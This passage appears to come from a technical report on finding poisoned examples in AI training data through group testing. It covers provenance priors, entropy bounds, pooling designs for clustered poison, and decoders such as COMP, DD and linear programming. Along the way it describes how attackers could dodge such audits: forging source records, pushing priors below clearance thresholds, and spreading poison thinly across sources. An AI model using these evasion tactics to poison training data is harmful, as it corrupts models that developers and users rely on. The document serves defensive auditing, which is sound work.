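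A small sample can't confirm the low prior for the trusted group. If the auditor reads 1,000 trusted examples and all are clean, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, more than 50 times the prior. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the five bad examples expected in the group, the auditor would have to read almost 43,000. Most of the saving depends on low priors like this one, which rest on the past record and on the assumption that nothing has changed since.

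### A floor above zero

Every example needs a prior probability of being poisoned above zero, however good its source's record is. By Bayes' rule, each test result multiplies the odds that an example is poisoned by some factor, so no result can raise odds that start at zero.

If the test is perfect and half the pools come out positive, each positive pool containing an example roughly doubles the odds that the example is poisoned, considered by itself. An example with a prior probability of 0.9% needs seven positive pools, and no negative ones, before it is more likely poisoned than not. At 0.0053% it needs 15, and at one in 100,000 it needs 17. Halving a small prior therefore adds only about one pool to the number needed, but a prior of zero stays at zero after any number of pools.

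Some published methods deliberately allow priors below any such floor. *Group Testing with Prior Statistics* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2014) declares an item clean without testing it if its prior is below P/(2n), where P is the allowed chance of error and n is the number of items. Even if all n items were below that threshold, the chance that any of them was defective would be at most P/2. For the running dataset and a 5% chance of error, the threshold is one in four million. This reasoning is sound if the priors are right, but an attacker who gets a source's prior below the threshold escapes the audit completely. An auditor who expects attackers should therefore keep every prior above it.

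Setting a minimum prior probability adds little to the auditor's uncertainty. If the records suggested that 90,000 of the examples carried no risk, giving each of them a prior of one in 100,000 instead of zero would add only about 16 bits.

### The entropy bound with unequal priors

With a uniform prior, the uncertainty about the running dataset came to n·h(q), or 620 bits. The same reasoning works when the priors differ. If the items are defective independently of one another, their uncertainties add up, and the total is

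H = h(q₁) + h(q₂) + … + h(qₙ).

This total is again a lower limit on the number of yes-or-no tests. More exactly, Li and colleagues show that any plan, adaptive or not, needs at least (1 − P)·H tests if its chance of error is at most P.

Each risky example has a prior of 0.9% and an entropy of 0.074 bits, so the 5,000 risky examples contribute 370 bits. Each trusted example has a prior of 0.0053% and an entropy of 0.00083 bits, so the 95,000 trusted examples contribute 79 bits. The total is 449 bits, and more than 80% of it comes from the risky examples, which are 5% of the data. This total is 28% less than it would be without provenance.

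The saving depends on how sharply the records separate good sources from bad. Each row of this table has about 50 poisoned examples on average.

| High-risk examples | Other examples | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100,000 at 0.05% | 620 bits |
| 20,000 at 0.2% | 80,000 at 0.0125% | 560 bits |
| 5,000 at 0.9% | 95,000 at 0.0053% | 449 bits |
| 500 at 9% | 99,500 at 0.005% | 297 bits |

In the second row, the records place 80% of the poison in 20% of the data, which sounds useful but lowers the bound by only a tenth. Even in the last row, where 90% of the poison sits in half a percent of the data, the bound falls by only about half. (All four rows assume independence. If one poisoned example makes its neighbours from the same source more suspect, the uncertainty is lower still.)

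### Searching in order of risk

An adaptive search can get fairly close to the bound. Li and colleagues prove that their method needs at most 2H + 6μ tests on average, where μ is the expected number of defective items. For the 5,000 risky and 95,000 trusted examples, that is about 1,200 tests.

The auditor sorts the examples by prior and cuts the list into pools that each have about an even chance of being clean. Such a pool holds 77 risky examples or about 13,000 trusted ones. The auditor then splits each positive pool into two parts that are about equally likely to contain poison, tests both, and repeats this until only single examples are left. Reaching an example with prior q takes about log₂(1/q) splits, which is seven for a risky example and 15 for a trusted one. Trusted examples are rarely poisoned, so the auditor rarely makes the longer search. Multiplying each example's number of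 splits by its prior and adding up the results gives roughly the entropy H, which is how H enters the bound.

Later methods need fewer tests. *The capacity of non-identical adaptive group testing* (Kealy, Johnson and Piechocki, 2014) reduces the average number from about 2H to H plus an error term. Because usually only one half of a positive pool contains a defective item, the auditor follows a single path to the first defective item instead of testing both halves, then tests everything left in the pool at once to check for another.

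*Group Testing with Non-identical Infection Probabilities* (Doger and Ulukus, 2021) describes a method that adds items to each pool, starting with those most likely to be defective, until the chance that the pool is clean falls to one half. Once the search has found a defective item, the items it skipped return to the queue and are pooled again by the same rule. The paper's bounds imply an average of at most about 580 tests for the running dataset, compared with an entropy of 449. The method makes no errors if the test is always correct. In the paper's simulations, it beat both earlier methods.

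### Fixed pools for groups of similar risk

An auditor who has to fix every pool in advance can't follow up a positive result with more tests, and the theory for that case is weaker. The non-adaptive design by Li and colleagues sorts the examples into blocks of similar risk and gives each block its own pools. Within a block, the square of the largest prior must be no larger than the smallest prior, so a block can span a wide range of priors. For the running dataset and a 5% chance of error, the first block covers priors from one in four million to 0.05%, and the second covers priors from 0.05% to about 2.2%. The trusted and risky groups fall into different blocks. Examples are tested individually if they have very high priors or their block has too few members.

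The number of tests in this design grows as H·ln n, a logarithmic factor that the adaptive search avoids. The proven guarantee is far too loose for deciding how many tests to run. Even with the most favourable reading of its constants, it gives roughly 19,000 tests for the running dataset, while 1,000 well-designed random pools would suffice without provenance.

Aldridge and colleagues give a more encouraging argument for items that fall into a fixed number of groups, each with a uniform prior. The auditor can run a standard random design on each group separately. As the groups grow, the total number of tests comes arbitrarily close to the entropy, provided that defective items are rare enough in every group and decoding time is unlimited. It is not known whether this extends to arbitrary priors. The risky group is also a borderline case, since 45 in 5,000 corresponds to an exponent of 0.45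 and the argument only works for exponents of about 0.41 or less.

If the COMP decoder is allowed to flag one clean example on average, the risky group needs about 1,060 random pools and the trusted group about 200, for a total of 1,260. Without provenance, the total is 1,565. Provenance therefore cuts the number of tests by about 20%, compared with a 28% reduction in entropy.

However, the trusted group's 200 pools would hold almost 16,000 examples each, and no detector discussed so far can read that much text reliably. If the detector can handle only 25 examples per pool, provenance helps in a different way. Each trusted example goes into one pool, which takes 3,800 tests, and each risky example goes into four, which takes 800. With a perfect test, these 4,600 tests leave about 130 clean examples under suspicion. The uniform plan left 14 with 8,000 tests and about 1,190 with 4,000. The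 provenance-based plan is a good choice for a developer who can accept deleting or rereading 130 clean examples.

### When the poison comes through a trusted source

These savings all depend on the priors being right. An attacker has good reason to make them wrong, by forging a record or by corrupting a source whose low prior was justified. Cryptographic signatures make forgery harder, but they show only that a file hasn't changed since a supplier signed it, not that the supplier or its contributors were honest.

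Suppose the numbers are reversed, with 45 poisoned examples in the trusted group and five in the risky one. The plan with separate groups fails badly. The trusted group's large pools are sized for five poisoned examples, so with 45, nearly all the pools test positive and COMP would clear only about 1% of the trusted examples. Even ten poisoned examples in the trusted group, which could happen by chance, would leave about 430 clean ones uncleared.

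Drawing the pools at random after the data are frozen doesn't help either, because this protects only designs that treat all examples alike.

The auditor could respond by planning for more poisoned examples in the trusted group than the records suggest, but this requires more tests. Planning for ten instead of five raises the total from 1,260 tests to about 1,450. Planning for 15 raises it to more than 1,600, which eliminates the savings from using the records.

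Random checks of trusted sources give some protection, but too little to replace the pools. If the trusted group holds 45 poisoned examples, reading 1,000 of its examples at random has a 38% chance of finding at least one. Reading 3,800 raises the chance to 84% but takes more than 600 hours. Such checks might still show that a prior is badly wrong, and attackers who know about them can't rely on any source being exempt.

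It seems better to use provenance only to add tests beyond the basic coverage. The plan with pools of 25 keeps that coverage by testing every trusted example at least once, in a pool small enough to be informative whatever the prior. If the 45 poisoned examples turn out to be in the trusted group, the plan leaves about 1,100 clean examples under suspicion instead of 130, but it still flags every poisoned example.

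Another option is to build the pools without using the records and apply the priors only in decoding. Aldridge and colleagues note that the standard guarantees for simple decoders still hold under unequal priors, because they depend on how many items are defective and not on which ones. Lau, Scarlett and Sun (2022), in *Model-Based and Graph-Based Priors for Group Testing*, also keep the decoder separate from the design, so it works with any set of pools. When they simulated wrong priors for correlated items, the results got worse as the error grew but remained fairly good unless the decoder badly underestimated how strongly the items were correlated.

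Srinivasavaradhan, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic group testing to control and monitor disease progression in a population*, prove a related result for fixed pools. With the best possible decoder, lowering any item's prior never makes a given set of pools more likely to fail, as long as no prior exceeds one half. An auditor can therefore design for the highest prior in the dataset and be safe for all lower ones. They also show that standard designs are within a constant factor of the best when the highest and lowest priors differ by no more than a constant factor. In the running dataset, these two priors differ by a factor of 170. Designing for the highest prior, 0.9%, would be safe, but it would mean planning for 900 poisoned examples and running far too many tests.

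### Unfamiliar sources and minority data

Priors that are too high can also do harm, because sources that seem risky from their records are often just unfamiliar. The only supplier of examples in a minority language may be new, small and rarely checked, and each of these traits would raise its prior.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured a similar problem in defences based on how examples behave in training rather than where they come from. One defence, EPIc, removes examples whose effect on the model is unlike that of the others. In a set of celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, it removed most of the poison, but also removed pictures of blond men, the smallest group, at a similar rate. The model's accuracy on its worst group was 40.5% with the defence working normally and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from deleting minority pictures.

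Overall accuracy stayed at 94%, so a developer who looked only at that number would have noticed nothing. Deleting the minority pictures also did not meaningfully improve security, since the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time with or without them.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested the opposite policy, which gives extra weight to examples the model finds difficult in order to help minority groups. It picked out 97% of the pictures of blond men, but also 99.9% of the poisoned pictures. The attack then succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned pictures from gaining weight. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by favouring whatever looks unusual.

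These experiments used images and no provenance, so they can't show how much harm priors based on origin would do, but a rough calculation can give an estimate. If the auditor flags an example as soon as it is more likely poisoned than not, the test is perfect, and half the pools are positive, then a clean example from the risky group is flagged after only seven positive pools. This happens by chance to one in 128, or about 39 examples. A clean trusted example is flagged after 15, which happens to one in 33,000, or about three examples. Clean examples from risky sources are therefore about 250 times as likely to be flagged, even though every prior is correct.

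Deleting the flagged examples costs the risky group under 1% of its clean data. If the developer instead drops the whole group based on the prior alone, all 4,955 clean examples are lost, and the five poisoned examples in the trusted group remain. The main protection for minority data is therefore to use provenance to decide how closely to test each group, and to delete nothing without a test result. A person can also read the flagged examples before deletion. There would be fewer than 100, which is about two days' work at ten minutes each.

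## When poisoned examples come in clusters

Provenance can give each source its own prior, but the plans above still treat examples within a source as independent. This assumption is often wrong for poisoned examples. An attacker who takes over one contributor's account can submit dozens of poisoned examples, and a script with a harmful template generates bad examples for as long as it runs.

Suppose that each of the 200 sources in the running dataset has a 1% chance of being bad, and that 5% of the examples in a bad source are poisoned. The expected number of poisoned examples is still 50, but they now come from about two sources with 25 each. When the auditor finds one poisoned example, the chance that any other example from its source is poisoned rises from 0.05% to 5%, whereas it would stay at 0.05% if examples were poisoned independently.

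These percentages are invented, and the theory of clustered defects comes mostly from work on disease and networks. The closest measurement on training data is the book-review experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which searching first for bad groups of reviewers made the poisoned reviewers much easier to find.

### Contagion and common cause

The examples in a bad source are poisoned because the same person or program produced them, which statisticians call a common cause. Poison doesn't pass from one training example to the next the way infection passes between people in contact, whose risk depends on who they met and whether those people were infected.

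This changes where to look next. After finding an infected person, a contact tracer checks that person's closest contacts. After finding a poisoned example, the auditor has no reason to suspect its neighbours in the file more than anything else from the same source. Once the auditor knows that a source is bad and what share of it is poisoned, further finds there reveal nothing about the remaining examples. (If the share is uncertain, as it will be in practice, each find still shifts the estimate.)

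Aldridge and colleagues mention early work on manufacturing in which a process goes wrong for a while and produces an unbroken run of defective items. Similarly, a script with a bug between two releases could produce an unbroken run of bad examples in data sorted by creation time. If the auditor knew that the 50 bad examples formed a single run, there would be only about 100,000 possible positions for it, or 17 bits of uncertainty instead of 616.

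A model built for disease can still be useful here, provided that nothing in it depends on one item infecting another.

### Bad sources and bad examples

The model in *Group testing for connected communities* (Nikolopoulos, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues, 2021) meets that condition. The population consists of F separate communities, such as families, with M members each. Each community is infected independently with probability q. Each member of an infected community is then infected independently with probability p, and nobody in the other communities is infected. Although the paper is about disease, family members don't infect one another in this model, so an auditor can use the same model with sources in place of families.

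The lower bound on the number of tests is again the entropy, which for this model is at least

F·h(q) + F·q·M·h(p) − F·w·h((1 − q)/w),

where w = 1 − q + q(1 − p)^M is the chance that a source contains no poisoned examples. The first term is the uncertainty about which sources are bad, and the second is the uncertainty about which of their examples are poisoned. The last term corrects for bad sources that happen to contain no poison, and it is practically zero here. The running dataset gives 16 bits for the sources and 286 for the examples inside them, so at most about 303 bits in total, compared with 620 for independent items.

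The bound falls only by half because most of the bits are needed to locate the poisoned examples within the bad sources. Locating one poisoned example among 2,000 takes about 11 bits, and locating one among 20 still takes more than four. A developer willing to drop whole sources could stop after the first 16 bits, but would also discard about 950 clean examples.

### Testing communities and members at once

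The fixed plan from Nikolopoulos and colleagues has two sets of pools. The first has one pool for each community. The second has mixed pools, each with one member from each of c communities, and every person belongs to one mixed pool. The decoder applies the COMP rule to both sets, so it never misses an infected person if the tests are perfect.

For the running dataset, this could mean 200 source pools of 500 examples and 500 mixed pools of 200, with one example from every source in each mixed pool. If two sources are bad, their pools test positive and the other 198 sources are cleared. Each mixed pool then contains only two suspects, one from each bad source. A clean suspect stays flagged only if the other suspect in its pool is poisoned, which happens 5% of the time. The 700 tests therefore leave about 48 clean examples flagged, along with all 50 poisoned ones.

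A second round would remove the 48. After the 200 source pools, a standard adaptive search among the 1,000 suspects needs at most about 330 more tests. Nikolopoulos and colleagues test members one by one when more than about 38% of a community is infected, because pooling saves no tests at that rate. At 5%, pooling inside the bad sources still saves tests.

In simulations with 1,000 people, in either 200 families of five or 20 classes of 50, methods that used the community structure needed up to 55–75% fewer tests than methods that ignored it. The adaptive version needed fewer tests than the ordinary counting bound, which is possible because that bound assumes no clustering. The fixed plan wrongly flagged about 1% of healthy people in the family simulations. In another simulation, where 15% of the results that should have been positive came out negative, a decoder that took the families into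 account missed up to 80% fewer infected people than one that didn't.

In the simulations, knowing the communities helped only when the infection rate inside a bad community exceeded about 15%. That threshold probably doesn't carry over to the running dataset, where the corresponding rate is 5%. About 3% of all people were infected in the sparser simulations, so 15% was only five times the average rate, whereas 5% is a hundred times the average in the running dataset.

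### Pools within a source and pools across sources

Under the community model, a pool with a examples from each of s sources is negative with probability

[1 − q(1 − (1 − p)^a)]^s.

This makes it possible to compare different kinds of pool for the running dataset, assuming a perfect test.

| Pool | Examples | Chance of a positive result | Information | Poisoned examples in a positive pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
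| All of one source | 500 | 1% | 0.08 bits | 25 |
| Part of one source | 90 | 1% | 0.08 bits | 4.5 |
| One example from every source | 200 | 9.5% | 0.45 bits | 1.1 |
| Seven examples from every source | 1,400 | 45% | 0.99 bits | 1.5 |
| Part of a source already known to be bad | 14 | 51% | 1.00 bit | 1.4 |

Although all 200 source pools together yield only 16 bits, they make a bad source easy to detect. A detector that suffers from dilution may well miss one or two poisoned examples among 1,400 and still detect 25 among 500. Nikolopoulos and colleagues assume that dilution doesn't occur, which is reasonable for a laboratory test that amplifies tiny traces of a virus, but not for a model reading text.

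The auditor can pool a random sample from each source instead of the whole source. A sample of 90 examples from a bad source includes at least one poisoned example 99% of the time, so the auditor could find nearly every bad source with 200 such pools, which cover only 18,000 examples.

However, a source pool can't show which of its examples are poisoned. Pools of about 14 examples from a bad source are best for finding them, because each pool is about equally likely to be clean or to contain a poisoned example. An auditor with a second round can use these pools on only the sources found to be bad in the first. In a fixed plan, the auditor doesn't yet know which sources are bad, and would need at least 143 small pools for each of the 200 sources, or more than 28,000 in total.

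Pools that mix sources avoid this waste. A pool with seven examples from every source contains 14 suspects once the source pools have cleared the other 198 sources. A random pool of 1,400 has nearly the same mix, so the auditor can keep the random design and add source pools to it.

With the COMP decoder, 200 source pools and about 710 random pools leave one clean example under suspicion on average. Random pools alone need about 1,200 tests for the same result. The saving is 24%, much less than the fall in entropy, partly because the 200 source pools provide only 16 bits of information.

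### Examples with several origins

A training example has a web domain, a contributor and a collection date, and any of these could be the cause of the trouble. Nikolopoulos, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2020), in *Group testing for overlapping communities*, let each person belong to several communities. Communities become infected independently, and each infected community then gives each of its members a separate chance of infection. If a bad contributor poisons 10% of their examples and something went wrong with 5% of those collected on a certain date, an example with both origins has a

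1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%

chance of being poisoned. The risk depends on membership and not on the condition of the other members, so this model also describes a common cause.

It assumes that each cause works alone, which isn't always true of provenance. When an attacker buys an expired domain, only the combination of domain and date is dangerous. The domain's older pages are fine, and so are other domains' pages from the same week. The auditor can handle this by defining "this domain after the sale" as its own community, but has to think of it beforehand.

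The simulations had 3,000 people in about 200 overlapping communities, with about 5% of people infected. With ordinary random pools, a decoder that used the communities reached zero errors at 1,200 tests, while two decoders that ignored the communities needed 1,800 and 2,100. But methods that treated overlapping communities as separate sometimes did worse than ordinary group testing.

The pool design in the same paper is a poor fit for training data. It begins with a pool for each community, made up of people who belong only to that community. Since every example has a domain, a contributor and a date, the paper's rule would require a pool for each combination of the three, and there may be almost as many combinations as examples. It seems simpler to draw one set of pools by domain, another by contributor and a third by date, and to add random pools to tell individual examples apart.

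### Links between near-copies

Sometimes the auditor knows which pairs of examples resemble each other but has no obvious groups. Lau and colleagues describe such links with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Write x_i = 1 if item i is defective and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern is then proportional to

exp(λ·Σ x_i x_j − φ·Σ x_i),

where the first sum runs over linked pairs and the second over all items. A larger λ makes linked items more likely to be in the same condition, and a larger φ makes defective items rarer.

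Lau and colleagues simulated 784 items, linked either in one large grid or in 16 separate blocks. Decoders that used the links generally made fewer errors than one that didn't, often by a wide margin. Even when the researchers replaced half the links given to these decoders with random wrong ones, the decoders still missed fewer defective items than the one without links.

The model fits near-copies better than sources. Suppose every pair of examples in a large source has a link of the same strength. By the formula, the source then has at most two typical conditions, and if there are two, more than half of the examples are defective in the worse one. So no choice of λ and φ describes a source that is either clean or 5% poisoned. The community model describes such a source better by adding one hidden variable for its condition.

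*Group Testing with Correlation under Edge-Faulty Graphs*, by Nikpey, Kim and colleagues (2022), makes an even stronger assumption. Each link in a known graph survives with probability r, and items that remain connected to each other are either all poisoned or all clean. The auditor knows the graph and r but not which links survived. For simple graphs, the method divides the items into small connected groups, tests one representative of each, and applies the result to the whole group. If ten versions of a text form a chain and each link survives with probability 0.99, all nine links survive 91% of the time. Otherwise, the representative's result may be wrong for some versions.

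Nikpey and colleagues measure the benefit by how many independent items would be equally hard to test. If a small share of errors is acceptable, n items in a chain or tree are roughly as hard to test as n·log(1/r) independent ones. A grid, which has about twice as many links, reduces this number by a further factor of 1 − r. In graphs made of communities, dense links inside communities and few between them reduce the effective number of items to the number of communities. Dense links everywhere reduce it to one, and sparse links give no benefit.

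This could save many tests on a dataset full of duplicates. Lau and colleagues show that if items come in groups of g that are either all poisoned or all clean, random pooling needs only 1/g as many tests, provided that the decoder uses the grouping. If the running dataset consisted of 20,000 sets of five copies, with ten of the sets poisoned, the counting bound would fall from 616 tests to about 121.

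But testing one representative of a cluster is unsafe unless the members are exact copies. If 5% of a source is poisoned, its representative will be clean 95% of the time, and the auditor will wrongly clear the whole source. Near-copies are also risky because attackers often make poisoned examples by adding a trigger to clean ones, as Lin and colleagues did with their red squares. The two versions are then almost identical, though one is poisoned and the other is clean. An auditor should merge only exact duplicates and keep all other examples as separate items in the test.

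### A model for any pattern

All these models are special cases of the one in *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs* (Nikpey, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2025). It assigns a probability to every set of items that could be the complete defective set. These candidate sets form a hypergraph, and the auditor has to find the one that is the actual defective set. The model can represent contagion, common causes, or a rule that two items are never both defective.

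The adaptive method looks for a pool whose result, positive or negative, will rule out at least a fixed share of the remaining probability. When no such pool exists, each remaining item is either almost certainly defective or almost certainly clean. The method then tests all the probably clean items together and, if that pool is clean, tests the others individually. A version of this method needs at most about 3.4H + 2u tests on average, where H is the entropy and u is a number that the count of defective items rarely exceeds. With u = 125, which the count in the running dataset exceeds about 3% of the time, the bound is roughly 1,300 tests. A thousand random pools would do better, so the bound is too loose to use for planning.

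Nikpey and colleagues also show that entropy can badly underestimate the number of tests needed when items are correlated. If exactly one of 26 examples is clean, there are only 26 possibilities, or 4.7 bits of entropy, but every pool of two or more examples tests positive. The auditor therefore has to test the examples one at a time, which takes about 13 tests on average. Pooling doesn't help find the few clean examples in a source that is almost entirely poisoned, so dropping the source makes more sense.

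The general model offers little for fixed plans so far. The gap between fixed and adaptive testing can be much larger with correlated items than with independent ones. Nikpey and colleagues analyse a compromise in which the auditor fixes the list of pools and their order but may stop early. Their bound grows as uH + u·log n, which is about 40,000 for the running dataset before any constant factor. The compromise may still be useful to an outside auditor, because the company would learn only the point at which the audit stopped.

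### Poison spread thinly over many sources

An attacker who expects the auditor to rely on clusters can spread the poisoned examples out, placing one in each of 50 sources instead of 25 in each of two. This takes more effort because the attacker must get into a quarter of all the sources, but open contribution pages may make that easy.

The entropy shows how quickly the advantage disappears. Each row has 50 poisoned examples on average.

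| Chance that a source is bad | Poisoned share of a bad source | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 303 bits |
| 5% | 1% | 460 bits |
| 25% | 0.2% | 599 bits |
| independent examples | | 620 bits |

With the poison spread over a quarter of the sources, knowing an example's source is worth only about 21 bits.

Relying on the wrong pattern is worse than relying on none. Under the prior in the first row, a bad source should contain about 25 poisoned examples, so a source with exactly one is nearly impossible. The prior probability of 50 such sources is about one in 2^2,400, compared with one in 2^620 under independence. If the test results are at all ambiguous, a decoder with this prior will tend to attribute the poisoning to a few sources that happen to fit the results.

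To fix the decoder, the auditor can assume a 90% chance that the poison is clustered and a 10% chance that it is spread independently. This adds little uncertainty compared with assuming the correct pattern from the start: 0.15 bits if the poison is clustered and 3.3 bits if it isn't.

No such trick reduces the number of pools. A fixed plan must include enough pools for whichever pattern turns up, and the thin pattern needs more than 600 even in theory. An auditor guarding against this attacker therefore can't use clustering to justify a much smaller audit, but can still use it to leave fewer clean examples under suspicion in an audit of the same size. The table compares three plans by the number of clean examples that COMP leaves under suspicion, assuming perfect tests. All three flag every poisoned example.

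| Plan | Tests | Two bad sources, 25 poisoned in each | Four bad sources, 25 poisoned in each | 50 sources, one poisoned in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pools of about 1,400 | 910 | 16 | 2,650 | 16 |
| 200 source pools and 710 random pools | 910 | 1 | 110 | 27 |
| 200 source pools and 500 mixed pools of 200 | 700 | 48 | 270 | 2,330 |

Combining source pools with random pools is the most robust design. If the attacker spreads the poison thinly, the combination leaves 11 more clean examples under suspicion than random pools alone, which hardly matters. The combination helps most when there are more bad sources than expected. Clustering makes the total number of poisoned examples vary widely, and even if the 1% estimate is correct, there is a 14% chance of four or more bad sources. In that case, most random pools planned for 50 poisoned examples test positive, but the source pools still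 clear all the good sources.

The plan with smaller mixed pools does badly when poisoned examples are spread thinly across sources, because 50 positive source pools leave 25,000 suspects and each mixed pool then contains 50 suspects. But its pools are much easier for the detector. If the detector can't handle pools of 1,400 examples, the auditor will have to put each example in several smaller mixed pools and run more tests.

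### Clustering and interference

Clustering is a property of the data, whereas interference, in which an example's companions change its verdict, is a fault of the test. Write u for the true list of poisoned examples and y for the test results. By Bayes' rule,

P(u | y) is proportional to P(u) · P(y | u).

Clustering belongs in the prior P(u), while interference belongs in P(y | u), which describes how the test behaves. An auditor who confuses the two may blame a source for the errors of an unreliable detector, or dismiss evidence of a bad source as a flaw in the test.

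Pooling examples by source makes it likely that harmless examples will be mistaken for poison, because examples from the same source are tested together. Suppose a source teaches computer security, and 500 harmless examples about break-ins together cause the detector to return a positive result. The auditor couldn't distinguish this from real poisoning using that pool alone, but can check by testing some of the same examples singly and in pools with examples from other sources.

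The random pools in the combined plan already provide such a check. A source with 5% poison should have about 25 examples whose random pools all tested positive. If the source pool was a false alarm, the source should have hardly any such examples.

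## Working back from pool results to suspect examples

Once the pool results are in, the auditor needs a decoder to turn them into a list of suspects. The simplest decoders use little more than the negative pools. The most elaborate combine every result with the test's error rate and the auditor's priors. A case with six items is small enough to check by hand:

| Pool | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
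| 1 | A, B, C | positive |
| 2 | D, E, F | negative |
| 3 | A, B, D | positive |
| 4 | C, E, F | negative |

Assume for now that the test never makes mistakes.

### Clearing and confirming

COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) clears every item in a negative pool and flags everything else. Pool 2 clears D, E and F, and pool 4 clears C. COMP flags the remaining items, A and B, although one of them may be clean. It typically errs by flagging clean items. With a perfect test it can't miss a defective item, because every pool that contains one is positive.

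DD (definite defectives) flags an item only if it is the last uncleared member of some positive pool. If the test is perfect, DD never flags a clean item, but it can miss defective ones, so its list may not explain every positive result. In the example, both positive pools have two uncleared members, so DD flags nothing and leaves both results unexplained.

The true set of defective items therefore includes everything DD flags and nothing outside COMP's list. An auditor could delete what DD flags and have a person read what only COMP flags. Both methods are fast because their computation grows only with the size of the test matrix. *Improved Constants in the Kautz-Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing* (2026) still treats them as the two standard decoders that need little computation.

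### The smallest explanation

A satisfying set is a set of items that would have produced exactly the observed results if those items, and no others, were defective. The example has three: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. COMP always returns the largest satisfying set. The smallest is usually a better guess because defective items are rare. Aldridge and colleagues note that it is the most probable set when all items have the same small prior probability of being defective.

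In the example, A alone and B alone are equally small answers. If exactly one item is defective and no item was more suspect than another at the start, they are also equally likely. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (2025) states the general rule that every set of the right size that fits the results has the same probability. A and B belong to the same pools, so no result from these pools can distinguish them.

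If each example is in 14 random pools, two examples are very unlikely to share all of them. But two suspects are still indistinguishable if every pool that contains only one of them also contains another defective example.

Finding the smallest satisfying set can take a very long time because it is a form of the set cover problem, for which no fast general method is known. SCOMP (sequential COMP) is a quick approximation. It starts with DD's list and finds the positive pools that contain nothing on the list. It then adds the suspect that appears in the most of these pools, and repeats until every positive pool contains at least one example on the list.

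*Novel Decoding Algorithm for Noiseless Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (Franco-Vivo, January 2026) refines this step with W-SCOMP, which gives a suspect more credit for a pool with few other suspects. Each suspect in a pool with w suspects gets 1/w of a point. A suspect in two pools with two suspects each scores 1, while a suspect in three pools with ten suspects each scores 0.3. W-SCOMP would therefore choose the first suspect, whereas SCOMP would choose the second.

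In simulations with 500 items, of which 5, 10 or 25 were defective, W-SCOMP identified the whole defective set slightly more often than SCOMP. Franco-Vivo also argues that W-SCOMP's score separates defective from clean items at least as well as SCOMP's, but the proof ends with an inequality checked only numerically. The method assumes that tests make no errors, and it uses no priors. An auditor with provenance records could divide each pool's point among the suspects in proportion to their priors instead of equally, although the paper doesn't try this.

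Linear programming offers another approximation. Give each item i a number zᵢ, which is 1 if the item is defective and 0 if it is clean. The smallest satisfying set then minimizes

z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ,

subject to two conditions: the numbers in each positive pool add up to at least 1, and those in each negative pool add up to 0. The hard part is the demand for whole numbers. If the decoder also allows fractions, standard software solves the problem quickly, and the decoder then rounds the answer. In the example, the software may return A alone, B alone, or a half for each, since all of these have a total of 1.

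Whenever DD identifies the complete defective set, SCOMP and linear programming do too. In a simulation by Aldridge and colleagues with 500 items, ten of them defective, SCOMP and linear programming did almost as well as an exact search for the smallest set consistent with the test results. DD was not much worse, and COMP was well behind.

### What the records add

Suppose that provenance gives A a 5% prior probability of being poisoned and B a 0.05% prior. Three possibilities fit the results, and their prior probabilities are:

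- A alone: 0.05 × 0.9995, or about 0.04998
- B alone: 0.95 × 0.0005, or about 0.00048
- both: 0.05 × 0.0005, or about 0.00003

Dividing by their total gives A a 99% probability of being poisoned and B 1%. The records can therefore show which example is more likely to be poisoned when the pool results alone can't.

If someone swaps the two records, B gets the 99% and A the 1%. The pool results are the same either way and show only that at least one of the two is poisoned. The choice between them comes entirely from the records, so an attacker who can forge a record can direct suspicion at a clean example. An auditor can't tell from the 99% alone that it depends on the records, but can find such cases by decoding twice, once with the real priors and once with equal ones, and marking every example whose verdict changes.

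The auditor could also run another test to decide between A and B. If the test is perfect, one pool containing A and otherwise only clean items is enough, whatever the priors. If 5% of results are wrong, two such pools would have to come back negative before B became more likely than A to be the bad example.

Priors fit easily into the linear program. Instead of counting every flagged item as 1, the decoder charges a price of

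ln((1 − qᵢ) / qᵢ)

for flagging item i, where qᵢ is its prior. The cheapest satisfying set is then the most probable one. A costs 2.9 and B costs 7.6, so the decoder picks A.

Provenance can strongly affect which examples the decoder flags. With the priors used earlier for the running dataset, flagging a risky example (0.9%) adds a penalty of 4.7, and flagging a trusted one (0.0053%) adds 9.8. If two risky examples would explain the results as well as one trusted example, the decoder flags the two risky ones because their combined penalty is only 9.4.

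### When results can be wrong

One wrong result can make COMP clear a poisoned example. In a plan with 1,000 pools for the running dataset, each example is in 14 pools. If 5% of results are wrong, a poisoned example has a 51% chance of being in at least one pool that wrongly tests negative. COMP would therefore clear about half of the 50 poisoned examples.

If the test sometimes gives false alarms but never misses poison, its negative results are still reliable, so COMP still catches every poisoned example. It does need more pools, about 11% more if a tenth of the clean pools test positive. If the test sometimes misses poison but never gives false alarms, every positive pool still contains poison. A model that reads text makes both kinds of error, so neither guarantee holds.

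Chan and colleagues adapt COMP to tolerate some negative results. Their decoder flags an item if a high enough share of its pools are positive. Suppose the plan has 2,000 pools, each example is in 28 of them, and 5% of results are wrong at random. A poisoned example should have about 27 positive pools and a clean one about 14. An auditor who flags every example with at least 24 will, on average, miss 0.6 of the 50 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about nine clean ones.

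Linear programming can tolerate errors by adding a penalty for each result it overrides. If each result is wrong with probability ρ, the right penalty is ln((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 2.9 when ρ is 5%. The penalty for flagging an example with a prior probability of 0.05% is 7.6, which is more than the penalty for overriding two positive results but less than the penalty for overriding three.

If all six items have a prior of 0.05% and 5% of results are wrong, the most probable explanation is that both positive results are false alarms and no item is poisoned. That explanation has a probability of 73%, and A and B each have about a 13% probability of being poisoned. If A's prior is 5% instead, its probability of being poisoned is 94%. When poison is rare, an auditor therefore needs several positive pools to distinguish a poisoned item from test errors.

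### Belief propagation

Counting the positive pools that contain each example ignores how likely the other examples in those pools are to be poisoned. A positive pool is strong evidence against an example if all the other members are probably clean, but it is no evidence if another member is certainly poisoned. Belief propagation accounts for this by passing messages back and forth between examples and pools.

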